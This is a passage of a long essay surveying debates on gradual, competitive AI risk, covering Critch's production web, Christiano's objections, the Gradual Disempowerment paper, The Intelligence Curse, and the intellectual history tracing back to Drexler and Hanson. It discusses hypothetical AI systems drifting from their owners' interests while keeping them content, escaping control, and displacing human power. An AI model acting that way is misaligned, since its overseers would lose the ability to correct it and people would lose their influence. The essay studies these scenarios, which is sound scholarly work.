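Drexler's replicators reach the same number, 69 billion, in ten hours. Critch pointed out the resemblance himself and called grey goo an even faster variant, with microscopic factories. But that many replicators would weigh only about a milligram, roughly enough to be visible, while that many factories would be running out of room, with about a third of a football pitch of the Earth's land each.

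Recent work has tried to base such figures on real industry. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes an industrial base that expands itself in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robot factories build more robot factories, and nanotechnology comes last. Damon Binder, a researcher at the foundation Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, using government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder extended the steel-and-robot example from two companies to the whole economy, calculating how quickly buildings and machinery could reproduce themselves if labour cost nothing. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) puts the answer at roughly one doubling a year.

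| Loop | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's replicators (1986) | 1,000 seconds | Under 3 hours |
| Critch's factories (2021) | About 9 hours | About 4 days |
| Binder's automated economy (2026) | About a year | About 10 years |

Binder's figure relies on present-day production methods, but the economy could not reach that speed at once because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. Economists accept the basic mechanism, in which machines make more machines. Trammell and Korinek found that automating production alone would sharply raise growth, while automating research alone might not.

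Binder also argued, in an interview for Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, that competition makes it hard for anyone to choose slower growth. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him objected that his analyses show fast growth is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair, because the tables show how fast machines could multiply if their owners reinvested almost everything, but not whether the owners would want to. Nothing in the tables implies that the machines would stop obeying people.

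### Would aligned firms do this?

Paul Christiano pressed that point in a long exchange with Critch in the comments on the 2021 post. He accepted that an economy of AI firms would be fully automated, trade at great speed and invest heavily, but argued that firms with perfectly loyal AI would do the same. He asked when an AI firm would use its resources against its own shareholders' interests.

Christiano argued that competition can force a firm to produce efficiently but doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. People today produce and save a great deal because they want something later, and loyal AI systems would do the same on their behalf. If every system in the web aims to benefit its shareholders, it isn't clear how the web as a whole could lose that aim. A loyal AI chief executive who saw disaster coming would warn the board. If food and oxygen ran short, loyal AI systems would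 work as hard to secure them as they had to secure electricity. Since the firms in Critch's story do none of this, Christiano concluded that their AI was misaligned and that the story was about the familiar problem of misalignment.

He also thought that looking after people would cost too little to matter. Suppose everyone else saves 99 per cent of their income and you save 95 per cent. Christiano estimated that your share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the loss is smaller still:

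10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69,

so you keep more than two thirds of your share. Ordinary taxes, he added, already move far more than that from people who save a lot to people who save little.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, whereas Christiano was treating it as something a system either has or lacks. Small shortfalls add up, and a system that does what its owners want 99.99 per cent of the time will almost certainly fail them at least once in a million decisions. The AI chief executive in his story at first meets regularly with the board, and the board corrects its mistakes. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will get worse. The board tells it to go ahead anyway, while wishing that all the other boards would stop doing the same. For Critch, the failure is that the boards cannot reach an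 agreement.

Christiano was not persuaded. He considered an AI that keeps its owners content day to day while drifting from what they really want a central example of misalignment. He asked again why the firms that cared only about production should win. Critch suggested that simple aims such as gaining power are easier to share than complicated human values, so the production-focused parts of rival countries' economies might cooperate better than the countries themselves. Christiano asked for a concrete case. He argued that if American and Chinese widget makers shared their methods, more widgets would get made, but an American firm that gave its methods away would lose money to one that sold them. Critch had no good example ready and said he would try to clear up the confusion in a later post.

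Another critic, the researcher Carl Shulman, asked what governments would be doing. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's output of about $130 trillion, and China more than $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing extinction. If their AI advisers were loyal enough not to lie about the danger, a few leaders could agree to slow down, much as they had avoided nuclear war. Shulman thought competition mattered mainly because it would lead people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom, so reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. Critch put the chance of extinction caused by two or more cultures gradually giving up control at 10 per cent or more this century, compared with at most about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single power.

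Christiano had the stronger argument about the story as Critch wrote it. Critch describes the firms as pursuing "objectives misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being", and never shows a loyal firm ruining its owners. But loyal firms can do that in principle. Suppose a hundred firms have separate owners, and each firm can earn $10 million by draining a river basin, which causes $20 million in damage spread evenly over all hundred groups of owners. A loyal AI drains the basin because its own firm's owners gain $10 million and lose only $200,000 from that decision. When all hundred do so, every group is $10 million worse off. Shulman answers that well-advised people would agree on a rule. That is plausible when a few governments can enforce it and the damage is obvious, but less so when the damage builds up slowly.

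Christiano's question also leaves out people who own no shares. Even a perfectly loyal firm works for its owners, so someone with no capital, wage or influence over the government gets nothing from its loyalty. For those people, who owns the firms and who can tax them matter much more than how well engineers have aligned the AI.

Critch and Christiano still disagreed largely about how much work supervision takes. One reader suggested that if a small team can check an AI manager in a couple of days, a firm that skips the check has made a small sacrifice under pressure, as Critch imagined. But if a check takes nearly as much work as training the system did, the alignment problem was never solved, and Christiano's description fits better. Critch thought companies would work hard on alignment for their own reasons, so a new researcher could do more good by helping firms and countries reach agreements.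 Christiano thought alignment research was still the easiest way to make progress.

### Later versions

Critch returned to the story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy that sorts large-scale AI risks by who is responsible for them. The production web comes under "diffusion of responsibility", where no single institution created the harmful technology. Critch and Russell gave the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real example. Trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market in minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage. Critch and Russell also cited oil and tobacco companies, which had spent years interfering with their own regulation, as examples of an industry that society finds hard to control even though people run it.

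The new version of the story separates two competitive pressures. Firms automate internally to work faster, and they prefer partners that have also automated because those partners close deals faster. Under the second pressure, a firm can lose business by employing people even if its products are still good. Critch and Russell also changed the firms' objective from production to a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human executives. This makes the misalignment easier to believe, because real executives have those aims. It doesn't answer Christiano's objection, since the firms still end up with goals their shareholders would reject. The ending is slightly more hopeful, though even the best case is a shutdown that causes decades of hardship. To prevent this outcome, Critch and Russell wanted companies to report their use of computing power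 and an institution to monitor how AI systems interact worldwide.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story with more attention to politics. In its version, countries use tax breaks to compete for automated companies, because they bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals for their workers. Firms formally keep their rules about human oversight, but once following the rules costs money, they treat them only as metrics to report.

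By October 2024 Critch had become much more pessimistic. His personal estimate in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* was a 35 per cent chance that the first development of AGI would cause human extinction, and about a further 50 per cent chance that people would survive that stage but die out after gradually handing the Earth over to machines. He called the second path "extinction by industrial dehumanization". He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last survivors to die in the 2040s. Deaths caused by AI escaping control counted towards the first path, even if automated industry followed.

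His reasons had changed too. In the 2021 scenario, the boards all wished that the others would stop. In 2024 Critch expected that a growing and increasingly powerful group of people would be content to see humanity replaced. He had hinted at this in his exchange with Christiano, where he imagined that a business culture concerned only with efficiency took over the country around it, using AI that served that culture faithfully. This version avoids Christiano's objection, because the AI can be perfectly aligned with its owners. But it also depends less on competition, since some of the people in charge now accept the outcome.

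Critch's remedy was to build up industries whose purpose is to look after people, and he went to work in health technology himself. Companies that make money by treating patients have a commercial interest in laws that keep people alive. He wanted humanity to lobby against machines as a special interest group, the way oil companies lobby against regulation. One reader asked how people could keep that influence once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch's plan depended on acting early. Within about five years, the caring industries would need to take a large enough share of the gains from AI for people to keep pace with the machines.

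## Gradual disempowerment: when institutions no longer need people

Critch's plan for a human lobby works only while people have some power to lobby with. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces that power to institutions' need for people. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they can't run without them. Once AI can do people's work and thinking, institutions will have much less reason to look after them, and people may lose their influence without anyone seizing it. The paper appeared in January, and later that year at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

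The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, mostly give people what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken.
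4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so one that stops serving people can make the others worse.
6. Therefore people may become unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently, and in the worst case unable to stay alive.

Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies human wishes, so the word applies to a tax office as well as a chatbot. Their argument doesn't require an AI that schemes or disobeys, because society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI did exactly what its operator asked.

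The premises imply only that people's influence would shrink. The conclusion that they couldn't recover it also assumes that nothing else protects people once institutions stop needing them, and that people fail to reverse the process in time. Most of the later debate has been about these two assumptions.

### Explicit and implicit alignment

Institutions tend to serve people because they depend on human work and thought. This tendency, called implicit alignment, is easy to overlook because every society has had it. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas don't need to care about the customer to supply her coffee. They do it because somebody pays them, and she can pay because she also does work that somebody needs. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for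 more than a century. People also steer the economy explicitly, through boycotts, strikes and donations, but this matters far less than their ordinary earning and spending.

AI could weaken both. A strike doesn't hurt an employer who can replace the strikers with AI, and an industry that people refuse to join on moral grounds can use AI instead. Households that lose their wages also lose their power as consumers, unless they own capital or receive government support. Kulveit and colleagues expected some of the damage to come early, because firms and students would stop paying for training in any skill that AI seemed likely to acquire. The resulting shortage of skilled people would make automation more attractive.

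States depend on people for taxes, administration and security. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work benefits when they are healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in schooling and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside while it overthrows the government. Automated forces would do neither, and AI surveillance might let a government break up a protest before it began. Voting is the explicit safeguard, but it may achieve less once officials no longer need voters' cooperation for anything else.

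Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, habits and stories as competing to spread, and until now all of them have needed human minds to carry them. A harmful idea could spread by exploiting people's weaknesses, but one that ruined its carriers tended to disappear with them. Co-author David Duvenaud gave the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. The sect died out, although a crusade and the Inquisition were also major causes. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most culture, ideas that are disastrous for people could keep spreading.

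The paper's early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted its conversations, newspapers reported on them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce a similar character in Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model. Sydney did little harm. People did much of the spreading, so the example shows machines taking part in culture but not yet sustaining it without human help.

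### Governments that live on oil

The best evidence about states that don't need their citizens comes from oil-rich countries. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government gets most of its income from a natural resource instead of from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues mention such states briefly, while *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Drago and Laine (April 2025), bases a whole argument on the comparison.

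Countries rich in oil or minerals often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the "resource curse". The Intelligence Curse, by Drago and Laine, predicts that governments and companies that get their income from AI will likewise lose their incentive to invest in people. Drago and Laine suggested watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies came to supply similar shares in other countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun. They expected it to be stronger than the resource curse because AI doesn't run out, and because oil states still need people to run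 their ministries and armies, whereas AI could do that work.

Oil states vary widely, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, found that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway, which was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a national fund. Another study cited by Drago and Laine found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already quite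 democratic did not.

The oil comparison therefore supports a weaker claim than the word "curse" suggests. A government that doesn't need its people's taxes may neglect them, unless they can vote it out or threaten it with revolt. Drago and Laine replied that surveillance and cheap drones would make revolts hopeless, so autocracies would probably succumb to the curse. Norway gives more reason for hope about democracies, but it is only a partial test because, like every oil state so far, it still needs people to teach, nurse, police and fight.

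There is older evidence that technology can change how many people a ruler needs. The Intelligence Curse takes an example from research on competition between states. Bronze weapons were very effective, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Drago and Laine feared that AI would concentrate them again.

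### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In the relative case, people may live better than ever but have a shrinking share of influence over what happens. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| System | Why it serves people now | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
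|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | It needs workers, who spend their wages | People are well off, but most production serves AI operations | People can't afford land, energy or other necessities |
| State | It needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Public services are excellent, but elections change little | The state treats people as a threat and governs by laws they can't understand |
| Culture | It needs human minds to carry it | Human art flourishes but has little influence | Ideas hostile to people spread among machines |

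"Gradual Disempowerment" uses many Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of relative loss in culture. Indigenous artists have better tools and can reach more people than before, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

People can receive a smaller share of income and still become richer. Suppose they receive half the income of a $100 trillion economy, and later 5 per cent of the income of an economy a hundred times as large. Their income rises from $50 trillion to $500 trillion, so they can buy ten times as much of anything whose price has stayed the same. But if the price of land has risen a hundredfold along with the economy, they can afford only a tenth as much land. Cheap entertainment and medicine wouldn't make up for that, because people need somewhere to live and grow food. Anyone who already owned enough land would be safe as long as the courts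 upheld their title.

A relative loss becomes absolute only if people must bid for scarce necessities against much richer buyers, or if the law stops protecting what they own. In Korinek's Malthusian race, people are outbid. Kulveit and colleagues add a reason to expect legal protection to fail too, since states would have less to gain from upholding people's rights.

### When a remedy moves the problem

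Kulveit and colleagues argued that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. Institutions that stay healthy might correct the others, since governments regulate companies, voters replace governments, and public opinion restrains both. But for decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence both legislation and the public's attitude to smoking. A company that profits from replacing people could similarly spend the money on lobbying and advertising, gain looser rules and more public support, and replace still more people.

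A remedy can also put more strain on another institution, which the paper calls shifting the burden. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a basic income. Consumer spending recovers, but the government now depends on the companies for money, and citizens depend on the government. Citizens lose some of the hold they had over the state when it needed their work and taxes, and the state gains a hold over them because they need its payments. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic's notes on the paper, one defender of the argument observed that a person who loses her savings can still work, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

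Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that many citizens on a basic income might become "full-time activists", because the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to pay their group more. He thought this would make politics so unstable that governments would look for ways to reduce their citizens' power.

Remedies in other areas have similar drawbacks. If the state restricts manipulative AI media, officials gain power over what people see and read. If citizens get more direct control of the state, it becomes more vulnerable to whatever ideas are spreading among them. Kulveit found that people he talked to often answered a worry about one institution by relying on another. When he raised the loss of wages, they said the state would redistribute. When he asked why the state would keep doing so, they appealed to democratic values, and when he asked where those values would come from,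 they went back to economics or government. Each answer was reasonable by itself but relied on an institution that would also need people less.

The critic suggested reducing the strain on the state by using taxes on AI to give everyone some capital. The law would require people to keep it invested and live on the returns. This is better than a yearly payment, because taking away people's property is more visible and drastic than cutting a budget. But people would still rely on the state to enforce their property rights.

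Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and building AI delegates that could represent people's interests at machine speed. They expected limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI and others didn't, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least power. They acknowledged that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

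### What the older pictures left out

Hanson's emulation economy was mainly about work and wages, and Critch's production web was mainly about companies. Kulveit and colleagues asked the more basic question of why governments protect people at all. If governments do so partly because they need people, then when people lose their jobs, they could also lose the legal protection that a comfortable retirement depends on. The 2025 paper develops Drexler's 1986 fear about discarded workers into a general account of institutions.

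Cultural change could also cost people power without first making them poor. The hobbyists in Bostrom's 2002 paper lose out to more productive competitors, but they never stop valuing their hobbies. If AI helps form people's values, they might come to think it right to hand over power, and do so while they are still rich.

Kulveit and colleagues also cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of "accumulative" AI risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society's economic and political structures until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Gradual disempowerment could happen without a collapse, since the economy and the state could work more efficiently than ever while doing less and less for people.

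### Pensioners and kings

Many people keep their rights without being economically useful. Pensioners vote and own property, and the law protects young children who can do neither. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a post written the day after "Prefer Law to Values", Hanson applied his 1994 argument about short and tall people to retirees, whom the rest of society could easily rob or kill but doesn't. He expected people to be just as safe among powerful robots if the robots gained their power gradually, obeyed the same laws and mixed with everyone else.

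AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) presents a recent version of this argument. Assadi proposes letting AI systems own property, so that they rely on the property system and have a reason not to undermine it by robbing or killing people.

These examples show that usefulness isn't the only thing that protects people, but pensioners and children live in a society that still needs most of its members. Workers expect to grow old themselves, parents love their children, and children will grow up to work. Much of this would no longer hold if nearly everyone stopped being useful at about the same time. AI systems wouldn't expect to become human pensioners. They might also be able to exclude humans without setting a precedent that could be used against machines, because the line between humans and machines is unusually clear. Hanson himself noted that violence is more common between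 groups that live apart, and one of his readers doubted that attempts to exterminate whole groups were rare.

One of the paper's defenders answered the critic with a different comparison, to the British monarchy. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. People might similarly go on owning companies and holding office in name only. Another participant objected that kings hadn't lost their power smoothly. Charles I was executed after trying to overrule Parliament, James II was deposed, and the execution of Louis XVI in France encouraged later British kings to give way. The objection seems right about how the monarchy declined, and it makes the example look more like a violent takeover than a gradual one, though the example still shows that a title can long outlast the power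 that went with it.

### Everyone, or everyone but a few?

The critic mainly objected that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people in charge. If people stop earning wages and AI systems earn none, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and loyal AI systems can invest for them. Like Shulman, the critic thought leaders with truthful AI advisers could probably agree on how to keep control, since only dozens of people run the strongest states and AI companies. The critic guessed that AI was about ten times less likely to disempower everyone after alignment was solved than to cause extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe.

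A defender of the paper asked in reply whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the president personally, it would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. If it served the government as an institution, the people in office might end up approving decisions they had no real part in making. The critic asked why they wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals.

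Another defender thought leaders might see disempowerment coming and accept it. A ruler could choose a hundred years of wealth and power and let an AI take over afterwards. Each ruler who did this would gain a short-term advantage, which would put pressure on the others to do the same. This is possible, but only if rulers care very little about the distant future, even though medicine might by then let them live to see it.

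The objection is strong against the claim that everyone would lose power, because neither reply gives a convincing reason for a small group of well-advised rulers to give up theirs. But people who have lost all influence over their government are in much the same position whether a machine or a billionaire now has it. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expected people's hold on the state to weaken gradually until much of the military was automated, after which there would probably be a coup or some other sudden seizure of power. On that view, gradual disempowerment matters largely because it removes the people who could have stopped the coup.

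The critic also questioned whether losing control would be bad, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might govern better and serve them more faithfully than they could serve themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* also accepts that some versions could resemble a utopia, but its main concern is that people might give up control unintentionally and in a way few would endorse. Christiano and Hanson likewise disagreed about whether comfort can make up for lost control.

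### Would good advice be enough?

Duvenaud called AI advice the biggest reason for hope, since loyal systems could warn people of danger and help them coordinate, but he gave two reasons why this might not be enough. First, people can foresee a disaster and still fail to prevent it. They have seen world wars coming, and some of their efforts to avoid war have made it more likely. Second, governments might not let citizens have fully loyal AI. No government wants to give its opponents an expert organiser of protests, so officials might keep the complete systems for themselves and give everyone else a restricted version.

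He gave online video as a small example of the coordination problem. Viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait, and its makers know it is clickbait, but any maker who switches to something more educational loses viewers. A loyal AI could explain this to each maker without changing their incentives. To solve such a problem, the AI's advice would also have to help people make and enforce agreements.

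The critic tried to make the best case for the other side. There might be about twenty leading AI companies across several rival powers. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them and their political allies, and companies might stop offering truthful AI on subjects that made them look bad. Countries might want an agreement but be unable to check that others were keeping it. To verify another country's AI, an inspector's AI would need to examine its code and training data, but that country wouldn't let in an inspector it hadn't examined itself.

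The critic found this more convincing than expected, but still thought it unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Companies would also want honest systems for their own use. Drago and Laine were more worried about timing. In The Intelligence Curse, they accepted that AI might eventually help people coordinate far better, but expected it to replace workers first. Both opinions are guesses about which abilities and institutions will develop sooner, and there is little evidence for either.

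### Where is the resistance?

Most of these objections come from people who study AI risk, but Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected from the perspective of social science that the gradual accounts leave out society's reaction. Kulveit and colleagues describe many positive feedback loops, in which one loss leads to another, but Jedlička found no negative ones, in which a loss provokes a response that limits it. He thought they treated people as onlookers and mentioned revolt mainly to explain how AI surveillance would prevent it.

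History suggests people would resist. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička pointed out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites. He imagined countries dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", whom it has displaced.

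Jedlička also doubted Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strict rules on AI and strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party controls both the technology and public debate about it, and the United States has mostly preferred voluntary standards. He expected AI to spread at different speeds and with different results in each. He introduced the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change how AI develops. This could happen before that AI arrives, and might even prevent it.

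Jedlička is right that the paper's mechanisms nearly all push in one direction. Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies, but they don't describe who would fight for them or how the fight might go. It is much less certain that resistance would change the outcome. Jedlička conceded that the Luddites' direct effect was often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the people in power, and that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Differences between countries also help only if the more cautious ones can compete with the rest. He offered his historical cases as aids to thought, and they can't show how likely a successful backlash is.

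The history of protest also gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and revolutions often succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. People would lose both advantages as AI replaced workers and soldiers. The critic suggested waiting until the problem appeared, since a gradual change gives people time to understand it and respond. But people could respond most effectively in the early years, while institutions still needed most of them, which is also when the losses would be smallest and easiest to dismiss.

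## Inherited or independently rediscovered

In 1986 Drexler feared that a state might discard workers it no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues built a theory around a similar fear in 2025 but cited nothing by him. They may have reached the idea themselves or got it from people who had read him. The same uncertainty applies to most of the writing that revived competitive accounts of AI risk. It affects how much anyone should believe these accounts, because a conclusion is better supported when several people reach it separately than when they have all read the same essay.

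### Four relations

| Relation | What happened | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The same author continuing | One person returned to their own earlier idea | Common authorship, with overlap in the details as well as the subject |
| Direct borrowing | The later author took the idea from the earlier work | An acknowledgement, a citation at the step where the author uses the idea, or an odd detail or mistake that appears in both works |
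| Borrowing through an intermediary | The later author got the idea from someone who had taken it from the earlier work | Evidence for both steps, ideally including a change by the intermediary that reappears in the later version |
| Independent rediscovery | The later author reached the idea without receiving it, directly or through others | A dated record from before any contact, a different route to the idea, or late discovery of the predecessor |

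Independent rediscovery is the hardest to show, because an idea could have reached an author by many routes. A missing citation rules out very few of them, since people forget where they heard things and pick up ideas in conversation. A citation is also weaker evidence of inheritance than it seems, because scholars routinely list similar work and sometimes find it only after finishing their own. An author can also inherit the outline of an argument and rediscover one of its parts, so several of these relations may apply to a single essay.

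### Drexler and the computer markets of 1988

Thirty-one years before his report on AI services, Drexler published a plan for markets inside computers with Mark Miller, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The plan appeared as three papers in one volume, and the main one is *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988). They called such systems "agoric", after the agora, the ancient Greek marketplace. Miller later helped to found a software company called Agoric, which presents the papers as foundational work on programs that trade with one another.

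In an agoric system, the owners of the hardware charge programs for storage and processor time. Each program passes its costs on to the program or person it serves, and may add a royalty for its author. Suppose a program charges a reader 10 cents to translate a letter. It pays 3 cents for processor time and 2 cents to a dictionary program, and its author keeps the other 5. The reader doesn't need to know that the dictionary program exists. In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) also replaced the central scheduler with an auction for processor time to decide which program runs next.

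These papers already contain much of the 2019 model. Miller and Drexler wanted programs to sell services based on their stored knowledge while keeping that knowledge private. They argued that human society may be the most intelligent system known, because a person who could do alone what specialists guided by a market do together would be a supergenius. Since a society has no goals of its own, they concluded that intelligence can exist apart from individuality, consciousness and will. In 2019 Drexler likewise argued that organisations that divide up knowledge and work already have superhuman abilities, and that intelligent systems need not resemble minds.

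Miller and Drexler also anticipated the argument over whether integrated agents would beat separate services. They took up the question of why firms exist if markets are so efficient, which the economist Ronald Coase had asked in 1937 and answered by pointing to the costs of trading, such as finding partners and negotiating. Miller and Drexler expected small programs to combine into "firms" wherever those costs outweighed the benefits of trade, and competition to settle how large the firms should be. Hanson drew on the same body of theory when he reviewed Drexler's report.

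The two works differ on what drives growth. In 1988 the hope was that markets would speed up AI by paying people to put their knowledge into programs. In the 2019 work, growth comes from AI that does AI research. Drexler's argument about collusion goes back at least to around 1990, when Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee, encouraged him to write up a method for getting trustworthy answers from superintelligent systems that nobody trusts. By his own account, Drexler put it off for more than 25 years.

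All this suggests that the 2019 report clearly continues Drexler's earlier work, with a new mechanism added. Its reference list doesn't show the connection, because it includes Hanson's *The Age of Em* but neither the 1988 papers nor *Engines of Creation*. Drexler admitted in the preface that he had made little effort to assign credit, and that familiar concepts "very likely have uncited antecedents".

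### What else the 1988 papers contained

These papers also contain parts of scenarios that other people published later. Miller and Drexler pointed out that a workforce of programs can grow almost instantly by copying. They also argued that competition would eventually push the price of a program's services towards the cost of the computing used, which is close to the wage rule Hanson published in 1994. They imagined programs that hire people, and programs that buy new hardware as an investment and lease space for it, much like the automated companies Alexander described in 2016.

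None of this alarmed Miller and Drexler, because they expected human customers to keep shaping the system by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues dispute that expectation. But Miller and Drexler did not assume that the programs would be honest. When another researcher, Thomas Malone, suggested that programmers could build traders that never take advantage of one another, they answered that programs on an open network would have many authors, each with reasons to exploit the others, and that programs which evolve might only have to succeed in the market. Christiano's influence-seekers arise from a similar selection process.

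The papers also deal with a small version of Alexander's closed loop. Two objects in a computer's memory can keep referring to each other after every other program has stopped using them. Such loops waste space and are hard to clear when they span machines whose owners don't trust one another. Drexler and Miller designed a storage market in which a loop must pay for the space it occupies, so a loop without outside customers runs out of money and is removed. For much the same reason, Alexander doubted that anyone would finance companies that served nobody. But his mines and robot factories are harder to remove because they produce what they need to keep running.

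Hanson knew about this work at the time. Miller and Drexler thanked him for suggestions and cited his 1987 draft on hypertext publishing. In a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, Hanson recalled working on Xanadu, an early hypertext project, from 1984 to 1993. Miller and Drexler named Xanadu's founder, Ted Nelson, among the people who inspired them.

The two older pictures therefore came from overlapping circles. Hanson could have taken the point about falling prices from the 1988 papers or contributed it to them. He could equally have derived it from textbook economics, in which competition pushes prices towards the cost of production. An acknowledgement can't show which happened. Hanson's picture of a copied person who must decide whether to accept a loan and a hard life has no counterpart in the 1988 paper on markets.

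### From Hanson to Alexander to Critch

Hanson's influence on Alexander is much easier to establish. Alexander wrote in his review of *The Age of Em* that Hanson had influenced his thinking "more than almost anyone else I've ever read". The idea of an ascended economy first appeared in that review. In the follow-up, *Ascended Economy?*, he borrowed Hanson's assumptions that AI is hard to build, that no intelligence explosion is near and that the economy will grow fast, but explicitly dropped the human-like workers.

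Alexander was more hesitant about Nick Land, whose work he read as describing an economy that acquires a kind of agency. He called his essay "inspired by" Land because he thought he might be misinterpreting him. He also drew on recent news. In 2016 programmers were trying to replace company management with software. One result was the DAO, an investment fund without managers whose members voted on how to allocate its money. His blog carried an advertisement for a group that used machine learning to choose investments. He thought that if someone combined the two, people might have no part in the business except to send money and receive it back.

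Critch listed Alexander's essay among earlier successes in thinking about processes that no single agent controls, but *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* names neither Hanson nor Drexler. Critch did compare his fastest story with grey goo, which Drexler had made famous, and with "Autofac", a 1955 story by Philip K. Dick. In Dick's story, automated factories keep supplying the survivors of a war, who can't make them stop. It was published 31 years before *Engines of Creation*, so a writer could have learned about runaway factories from science fiction without reading Drexler or Hanson.

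Critch may have borrowed from Hanson indirectly, through Alexander. Alexander had replaced Hanson's copied people with ordinary software, and Critch's companies also run on ordinary software, but this is weak evidence because almost anyone writing in 2021 would have made the same choice. Critch reported that his stories had reminded more than one colleague of "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander's 2014 essay about systems that persist although everyone hates them. Their reaction confirms the resemblance but doesn't show where Critch got the idea. Critch cited the essay as related thinking and never said that the production web came from it.

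The connection with Drexler is harder to judge. One reader of Critch's post thought its main insight was already in Drexler's work, but that the 2019 report was "completely unreadable and so no one cared". If so, Critch might have rediscovered it. However, Drexler thanks Critch in his acknowledgements, along with Christiano, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and David Krueger, an AI researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. Drexler also described the drafts he had circulated since 2016 as widely read.

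Several of the revival's main authors were therefore in touch with Drexler before they published their own accounts, so the missing citations are weak evidence that they knew nothing about his work. The contact doesn't prove that any of them borrowed from him, since his thanks covered everything from ideas to criticisms of style, and Critch may have influenced Drexler.

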